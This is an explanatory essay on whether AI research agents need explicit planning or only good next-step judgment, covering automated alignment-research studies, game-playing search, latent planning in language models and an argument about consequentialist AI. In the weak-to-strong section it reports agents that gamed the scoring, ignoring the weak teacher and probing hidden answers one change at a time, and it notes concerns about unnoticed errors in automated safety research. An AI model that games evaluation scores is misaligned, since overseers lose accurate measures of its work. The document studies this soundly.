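Researchers can avoid hindsight by comparing a model's choices with what successful scientists did. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) does this with papers chosen for talks at a major machine learning conference. At each stage of a project, an AI agent receives the material for that stage and produces its own version of the work, which scores higher the more closely it matches the human one. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model whose training data ends before the papers appeared. This method measures agreement with good researchers, so an agent that found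 a better route than theirs would lose points.

Anthropic's test also can't show whether a model planned, because it records only the suggested step. Its problems favour one-step judgment. A crashing training run has a cause, and the researcher usually learns within the session whether she has found it. These are close to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein expect intuition to become reliable.

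### Whether good next steps add up to a good project

Anthropic describes everyday research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions", so it considers the test relevant to whether a model could run an investigation by itself. If that description is right, a model might not need a long plan, because it could reach a result by repeatedly choosing a good next step, though this depends on what happens after it chooses a wrong one.

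Suppose a project needs 20 decisions and a researcher gets each one right 90% of the time. Her chance of getting all of them right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a single mistake ruins the project, she will fail about 88% of the time.

Now suppose she notices each mistake at once and loses only the step she wasted on it. She then needs 1/0.9 = 1.11 attempts per decision on average. With the same judgment as before, she now finishes the project every time, in about 22 steps on average instead of 20.

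Most mistakes cost something between one step and the whole project. If there are n decisions, the chance of getting each one right is p, and a mistake costs k steps, then

expected steps = n + n × k × (1 − p) / p

where (1 − p) / p is the average number of mistakes before each right choice. The table gives the result for 20 decisions.

| Chance of choosing right | A mistake costs 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
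|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 31 | 64 |
| 70% | 29 | 63 | 191 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 | 420 |

The 64% from Anthropic's test doesn't belong in the first column, because a suggestion can beat a poor human choice and still be wrong.

When a mistake adds one step, a researcher who is right half the time finishes in 40 steps, so better judgment can save her at most 20. If each mistake adds 20 steps instead, raising her accuracy from 50% to 90% saves more than 350. Krebs worked with tissue slices, which puts him near the left of the table, where mistakes add few steps. This helps to explain how he could make progress by reacting to one surprise after another.

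A chain of fairly good judgments is therefore enough when mistakes are easy to undo, but not when a choice commits years of work or most of a budget. At 90% accuracy, the researcher makes about two mistakes per project, and even one is too many if it uses up a laboratory's computing budget for the year on the wrong training run. For a choice like that, the laboratory needs much better judgment or a way to test the choice beforehand using little of the budget. Explicit planning may provide either, but so may long experience with similar choices, if anyone has such experience.

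The calculation also assumes that the researcher notices her mistakes. If she misses one mistake in ten and carries on, about 20% of her projects will end with a hidden error in them. If she misses half, about two-thirds will. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about such errors in AI safety research, where good work is often hard to tell from bad. They argue that even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, the results could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems spot.

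She must also be able to choose differently after a failure. In the formula, each new attempt has a 90% chance of success regardless of earlier failures, but someone with a blind spot may keep trying variations on the same mistake. Experiments with whole projects show how far AI agents meet these conditions.

### Projects with an automatic score

An agent can most easily notice a mistake when a computer scores every attempt. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem scored this way in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, which is called weak-to-strong supervision. It resembles the difficulty people would have supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

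The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better from a much smaller teacher model that often got this wrong. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75 of the gap.

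Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 0.97 of the gap for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than the two people, and were free to invent methods instead of tuning existing ones.

People chose the problem and the measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the problem unusually well suited to automation. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using the strong model's internal workings or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as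 much as the human researchers.

However, the agents did worse when Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them detailed guidance that prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposing ideas to a full training run. Without a fixed order, the agents designed quick tests of an uncertain assumption and started full training only if it held, much as Steinhardt recommends. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice and the agents wasted computing time on them. These observations come from development runs, not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that responding to results helped more here than planning ahead.

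The agents also learned from the details of a failure. An automatic search that uses only scores might drop a whole approach after one bad result. An agent could read the training records, find that a bad setting had made training unstable, fix it and try again. In terms of the calculation, reading the records improved the agent's next choice.

The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they adapted it poorly, but they found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents start with.

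Some agents exploited the scoring. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden correct answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries but hadn't predicted any of the tricks. An agent can make thousands of easy corrections and still go wrong if its target isn't quite what people wanted.

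Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for a lack of taste by running many cheap experiments, which might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have picked early. The table supports this when each mistake takes little time. Each training run in the study took less than two hours, so an agent could be wrong many times in five days. The same agents would gain little from this approach if each attempt took a month.

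A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a broader set of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and following disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

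In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short description of its first choice. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. This is close to a chain of one-step judgments, because the agent was asked to rank methods to try now and was never asked to plan later rounds. It may have thought further ahead on its own, but after each round it started a fresh session with only a file of notes on what it had tried.

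The score combined results on three to five benchmarks, and a model received no credit unless it improved on all of them. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for more testing kept their advantage on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

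This is weaker evidence about taste than it sounds. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 the agents had tried and scored. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. The comparison mainly shows the advantage of being able to correct mistakes, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison between people and agents.

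Their test of human guidance is more informative. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. An agent with a human idea had to try it faithfully first, and could then improve or drop it. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting directions had helped in the weak-to-strong study. This may be because all the agents in the later study began with the same survey of published research, so even those without a researcher's idea had plenty of human ideas to draw on.

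In both studies, people had already decided which problem to solve and how to recognize success. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder failures that appear only after days of work, because agents could then try far fewer methods. They expect to need better taste in those cases, and suggest training models to predict which methods will work before anyone runs them and improving the agents' decisions about what to try first and when to stop.

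### Projects without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent received the question and had six days to write a paper on it, with $3,000 for its own running costs and separate computing time for experiments. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

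One question was how language models take on different personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that succeeded in the study by Chen and colleagues.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the conclusions unsupported.

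Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to those the human researchers had started with. The agents then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One reviewer observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, which is often the order Weitzman's rule gives. But the rule assumes that trying a project reveals its worth, and a small test often yields too little data to do that. An agent that treats such a test as final will drop its best ideas first and end up with whichever modest claim is hardest to disprove.

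They were also slow to abandon a failing project. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist, and it never changed course. Kirgis and colleagues note that their instructions to the agent may have encouraged this, since it had to deliver a paper and couldn't report failure.

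Both agents could ask another AI system to review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding qualifications and running extra checks, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had noticed that something was wrong and had the time and money to start again, but they didn't, so it was no advantage to them that their mistakes were easy to undo.

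More planning might not have prevented this. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A planner might have compared another round of revisions with a fresh start and seen that there was time for the fresh start. But a one-step judge could reach the same conclusion if its score took the remaining time into account, as the score used by the small network trained to search for rare molecules did with its remaining tests. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

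To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, they repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but most of the failures recurred. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the most promising one properly.

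Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and many of the agents' records so that others can check their interpretation. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them on more papers.

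Comparing this with the automatically scored projects is still useful because Claude Opus 4.8 appears in both. It improved steadily over dozens of rounds when it got a score after every half-hour training run, but it was bad at judging for itself whether a result was convincing or whether a whole approach had failed. The two tasks also differed in other ways, including how good the result had to be, so the missing score may not be the only reason it did worse.

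### Who sets research directions in the laboratories

AI companies still leave most of these judgments to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also announced it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

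OpenAI sorted the text written by its researchers' coding agents by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, though the amount of every type of work had grown since January. This is weak evidence about whether people or agents make the decisions, because a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code. Records of human corrections are more direct evidence. Among tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

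Anthropic published its own measure later that month. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so it can lead a task that someone else chose. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at the next level would identify the problem itself, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached this level in any area it measured.

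These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic based its index on internal messages and other work records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the September figures.

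The same division of work appears outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that the real question raised by the weak-to-strong study is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. The companies' figures can't show this, because they measure which decisions people have handed over to models. A company may keep setting its own priorities even after a model could choose them well.

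## What explicit search adds to a learned judgment

When a researcher or an AI agent chooses well, it is hard to tell how much of the choice came from judgment and how much from planning. The two are easier to separate in board games, because the strongest programs combine a neural network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead, and developers can switch off the search to measure how well the network plays alone.

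### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning from that position.

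The search uses both. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows the tree downwards. At every point it takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, P is the network's first guess, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The search tries a move early if the network's first guess favours it, but the bonus U shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to the move only if it leads to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took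 about 0.4 seconds, and it favoured the moves that the search had visited most.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusts the network so that its first guesses match the search's choices and its position values predict the eventual winners. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches produce better training examples.

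Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The fully trained network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

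The search can't play without the network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions. At the start of training, when the network's parameters were random, the program played at random even though it searched before each move. Search therefore added almost nothing at that stage, but it added more than 2,000 points once the network had learned to judge positions well.

The network's judgment was slow to absorb some knowledge from the search. In a "ladder", one player chases a group of stones across the board in a forced sequence, and a single distant stone can decide the result. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. A beginner can follow a ladder one move at a time, but judging it at a glance requires connecting stones on opposite sides of the board.

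Measurements of a later Go program, KataGo, show how the gain grows with the amount of search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search. Eight simulations per move add about 325 rating points, and 512 add about 1,762, putting it more than 600 points above the best human player. Each doubling of the search adds a roughly constant amount, so the first few hundred simulations add far more than the next few hundred. The study's main finding, though, is that programs trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses could beat it even when it searched, so search can fail to correct flaws in the learned judgment it relies on.

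### Playing chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching during play. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores and had it play the move with the highest predicted score. In the notation of the Bellman equation, the network learned Q(s, a) and used it to choose each move by one-step judgment.

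The network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast online games. It can't have memorized the answers, because new games quickly reach positions that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search. The tournament ratings can be compared with one another, but not with the rating against people.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
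|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, values only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
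| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero's successor for several games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open project built on the same idea. Search raised both more than 400 Elo points above their best search-free versions. The new network finished about 400 points behind Stockfish, the engine it learned from, so Stockfish would score roughly 90% against it. The gap is much smaller on the puzzles, which require the whole winning sequence. Scoring each move well enough can therefore produce a correct sequence, but a network that only scores moves still loses to a similar one that also searches.

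The network sometimes drew or even lost positions that it was winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced win as 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so when several moves had the top score, the network could drift between different ways of winning. They fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the winning moves. A plan would have kept the network on one route, but so would a score that fell slightly with each move still needed. A research agent could drift in the same way if it scored projects by their chance of eventual success, because putting off the work wouldn't lower the score.

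A smaller version of the network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on scores for every legal move, compared with 65.7% when trained on the best move alone. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the number of examples, since a position has one best move but about 30 legal ones. Published research is closer to the best-move data, because a paper records what its authors did and rarely says how good the projects they turned down were.

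### Paying for search in advance

The chess network doesn't search during play because Stockfish did the searching beforehand. This is amortized planning, the same method that let Nguyen and colleagues' small network choose molecules without simulating later tests. The planner does its work once, for training, and the trained network can use the results in any number of decisions.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search can be replaced by additional training. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. On a 9 × 9 board, multiplying the training computation by 10 let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search. This trade-off held until the search contained only a single position. At that rate, replacing a search of 512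 positions with pure judgment takes about 200 times as much training.

Jones was surprised, because he had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Compute is thus better used on training for a program that will make millions of similar decisions, and on search for one that will make a few unusual ones. A laboratory chooses a new field perhaps once a decade, so by this reasoning it should be willing to search for a very long time before choosing.

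But all Jones's networks, including those that ended up needing no search, had learned from games played with search. The search also had exact information about what position would follow each move and who had won at the end. His exchange rate applies when a network can learn from a planner with those advantages. It doesn't imply that more training can replace planning where there is no good planner to learn from.

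### Whether a one-step player looks ahead internally

Switching off the search removes the explicit planning, but the network could have learned to do some planning internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such planning in the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. This network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and outputs a probability for each move.

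Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test which squares mattered to its choice of move. They used puzzles in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player then makes the decisive move. In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, the numbers for h4 should matter to that choice before any piece has moved there.

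They tested this with a technique called activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original board. If the network then gave the original board's best move a lower probability, it must have been using information stored at that square.

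Patching the square of the player's second move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would lower 50% only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe, a small model trained on the network's internal numbers, identified the player's second move 92% of the time.

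These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without a built-in search, but not how often it does so. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because those were the most likely to need look-ahead. In a quiet position, Leela may recognize a good move without looking ahead, as a strong human player often does.

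Later work extended and qualified the finding. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs that Leela considers several possible lines and looks up to seven half-moves ahead, counting each player's move as one. The signs were weak at the seventh half-move and varied with the type of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network can represent the winning line and still play a different move.

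### Planning inside language models

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it produces only one word or part of a word at a time. Rhyme is a simple test of planning because a poet who thinks of the rhyme only at the end of a line will often get stuck. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It found that the model had represented "rabbit" before beginning a second line about hunger like that of a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

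In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning by two conditions. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to produce that word, and must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Among the five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 that they examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an", and it did worse when they suppressed its representation of "accountant". On couplets, Qwen3 often chose a rhyme early, which meets only the first condition, but even the larger versions seldom prepared the rest of the line for it.

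Finding information about a later word in a model's internal state is weak evidence that the model is planning with it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict a couplet's rhyme from the internal state of several open models at the break between the two lines. The probes worked well on the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one taken from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models hardly ever switched, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models had the information at the line break but used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme.

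Other studies found more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of both halves of planning in 23 open models by adding a representation of a chosen ending, which changed the earlier words to suit it. This shows that the models can use a goal they are given, which is less demanding than forming one unprompted. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that they keep information about valid continuations they don't use. For problems that need written reasoning, however, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes that a model's internal state mainly prepares the next step, and that the model is unlikely to have a full plan of its reasoning before it starts writing.

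A single output therefore can't show that no planning took place. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict experimental results without written reasoning. It may have matched the two methods against patterns from its training, or worked through part of the experiment internally. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would need an intervention like Jenner and colleagues'.

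However, a network can probably plan only so far without writing anything down. Its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before producing an output. Leela's look-ahead seems to stop at about seven half-moves, and the language experiments mostly concern the next few words. A model that writes can plan further because it can read its earlier steps and build on them. An AI system that planned a research project through twenty dependent decisions would most likely have to do much of that planning in writing, where developers could look for it.

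### Why research is harder to search than a game

A chess program can compute which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and who has won. A scientist usually can't do any of this. She can't list every possible experiment, she runs an experiment because she doesn't know the result, and she may not find out for years whether the project was worth doing. She can imagine a tree of later steps, but she has to fill it with her own guesses.

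The mixed view of research taste holds that judgment proposes experiments and planning corrects them. Taste, on this view, is a learned sense of the value of information, or how much a researcher would learn from one experiment compared with another. Planning can refine her choice, for example by revealing that two experiments would answer the same question or that a cheaper one should come first. But any plan eventually reaches a point where she must use taste to judge how informative the next step would be. On this view, further thinking therefore helps less and less until a new result comes in.

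A simple model shows why that could happen. Suppose the worth of possible plans varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher scores each plan, but her score is the true worth plus an independent error with standard deviation e. If she compares n plans and takes the one with the highest score, the expected true worth of her choice is

m(n) / √(1 + e²)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

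| Plans compared | No error | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Someone with perfect judgment who considers 10 plans does better than someone with an error of 2 who considers 1,000. If the second person increases the number of plans she compares from 100 to 1,000, the worth of her choice rises from 1.12 to 1.45. Halving her error with a pilot study of each of the original 100 plans would instead raise it to 1.77. Comparing many plans also makes her overconfident. The plan she rates highest of the 1,000 gets an average score of about 7.2, five times its true worth, because it tends to be one she has badly overrated.

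Feedback therefore helps more than further thought when judgment is poor, consistent with the mixed view. The claim is weaker when judgment is good. When judgment has no error, going from 10 plans to 100 adds almost a full point in the model, so a long search should help wherever a researcher can check her guesses without running a slow experiment.

Formal mathematics is such a field, since a computer can verify each step of a proof written in a suitable language. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's method, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It needed up to three days, much longer than the human contestants had, but the extra time was useful because it could keep using the proof checker to find out what worked. Well-tested physics similarly helped the Apollo engineers compare whole routes to the Moon on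 paper.

Both cases are consistent with the mixed view, because the proof checker and the physics supplied feedback that a biologist would have to get from the laboratory. They also show that how far ahead it is useful to plan depends on the field. Such feedback helps with only part of taste, since a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that anyone should care about it.

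A learned judgment of research also goes out of date, unlike a judgment of Go, where the rules stay the same. As a field moves on, its problems become less like those a researcher learned from. Planning can't fully make up for this, because her predictions of later steps come from the same old experience. She needs new results to update both her judgment and her predictions, and an AI system trained on past papers would too.

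### Search in AI research agents

AI research agents that use tree search usually build the tree from experiments they have run, as Foster and colleagues' agent does. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, can add an imagined position to its tree in a fraction of a millisecond. At half an hour per experiment, 1,600 experiments would take one machine 33 days.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *The AI Scientist-v2*. It works in four stages: getting a first version of the experiment to run, tuning it, carrying out the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. In each stage, the agent writes several variations of a program, runs them and develops the most promising. The best program from one stage becomes the starting point for the next. The team submitted three of the agent's papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one received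 scores high enough for acceptance. This is a notable result for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the tree search contributed, because the language model, the instructions and the choice of topics also mattered.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated some of these influences in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their agents wrote programs for past data science competitions. One version always built on the program with the best score so far, another used a search like AlphaGo Zero's, and a third bred new programs from a population of earlier ones. When the agents used an existing set of instructions for drafting and revising programs, the other two versions did little or no better than the first. The best combination of search and new instructions raised the share of attempts that would have earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. Search helped only when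 the agent could propose good revisions, as with AlphaGo Zero's untrained network.

They also found that the agents often submitted the wrong program at the end, because the scores an agent could see didn't exactly match the hidden scores used to award medals. This is the error in the simple model above, and trying more programs makes it worse.

Tree search makes mistakes easier for these agents to recover from, because an agent can return to an earlier program when a line of work fails. It can do that without looking more than one step ahead.

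*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write research plans. Models received the central idea of each of 200 papers from a leading machine learning conference and had to turn it into a plan covering earlier literature, methods and experiments. A second model marked each plan against yes-or-no criteria drawn from the published paper. Given a one-line instruction, GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, met 62.0% of the criteria.

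Some models then worked as agents that could search for and read earlier papers, with a limit of five searches and five readings. GPT-5 scored 61.9% this way. GPT-4.1 improved from 34.9% to 47.4%, but Huang and colleagues report that the agents did no better overall than models with fuller written instructions and no tools. The agents sometimes picked up loosely related papers that misdirected their plans. When Huang and colleagues supplied up to three well-chosen papers instead, scores generally improved, by as much as 9.9 points.

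The test leaves open whether planning ahead helps research. The agents' tools gave them more to read, but the test didn't require them to predict results or compare sequences of experiments. Every model also started with an idea that had already led to a successful paper, so the test didn't involve choosing a problem.

One of their smaller experiments bears more directly on amortized planning. They trained GPT-4.1 and its smaller version on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from published papers to try to teach them to plan. Both models got worse and invented more of their references. The chess network learned well from a planner partly because Stockfish had scored even the moves nobody played. A language model derived the research plans from finished papers, so they described the approach that worked and left out the alternatives the researchers had rejected.

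## Whether large, novel research forces an AI to plan toward outcomes

Learned judgment has done best where people already knew what counted as success and new cases resembled old ones. Curing cancer would take years of work on problems nobody has faced before, and some AI safety researchers think no system could do it by learned judgment alone. They expect that such a system would also need consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions based on their expected outcomes.

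Being able to plan, planning to settle one question, and wanting a distant outcome are different things that are easily confused. An AI running the biologist's laboratory can plan if it can work out, when asked, what would follow from each of her three projects. It plans to settle one question if it works out these consequences to choose between the imaging rig and the surviving cultures, and then stops. It wants a distant outcome if it cares whether anyone ever overcomes drug resistance and chooses all its actions, inside and outside the laboratory, with that goal in mind. A system could plan a whole research programme on request without caring whether anyone carries it out.

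### The argument from new obstacles

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) makes the most detailed case for planning. Barnett and Gillen wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, but the views are their own. They consider AI systems that could carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or at least speed up such research enormously.

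Their first premise is that people can specify such work only by its outcome. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer the way a recipe lists the steps for baking a cake. People can only describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell without otherwise harming the patient.

Barnett and Gillen define this kind of goal by what bears on whether someone has achieved it. Write A for the early actions, S for the later state of the world and G for success. The goal is consequentialist if

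P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's condition after treatment, she learns nothing more about whether the treatment worked by finding out which experiments led to it. But to judge whether researchers followed a rule such as "get approval before every animal study", she would need to know what they did. Barnett and Gillen call such rules constraints and expect real systems to have both kinds of goals.

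The second premise is that the obstacles in large, novel research are varied and unpredictable. Scientists on the Manhattan Project couldn't calculate some integrals with existing methods, so they invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from random samples. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wanted to know how nerve cells carry signals, but most nerve fibres are too thin to hold an electrode. They could do their experiments because some squid have unusually thick fibres.

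Third, fixed rules of thumb fail on new obstacles. A developer could try to prepare a response to every possible obstacle in advance, but this would take a huge amount of computation, and the system would still have no response to an entirely new kind of obstacle. Working out a way around each obstacle as it appears takes less computation. To do this, the system must also recognize a good new strategy, meaning one that still leads to the outcome.

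Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system capable of large, novel research must work out strategies for reaching the outcome as it goes along. They don't claim that it would plan perfectly or never give up. People often give up on goals, yet they plan well enough to have reshaped the world. Applied to research taste, the argument implies that good habits, such as repeating any odd result that is easy to repeat, work only until a project meets a problem for which they are wrong.

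### Where the premises are weakest

The first premise describes the whole task, but a system that works on part of it may not need the whole task's goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has replied that this kind of research doesn't seem to need especially long-term goals. For example, researchers working toward a cancer cure can study why a certain tumour resists a certain drug, and the answer has scientific value even if whoever found it wasn't thinking about a cure.

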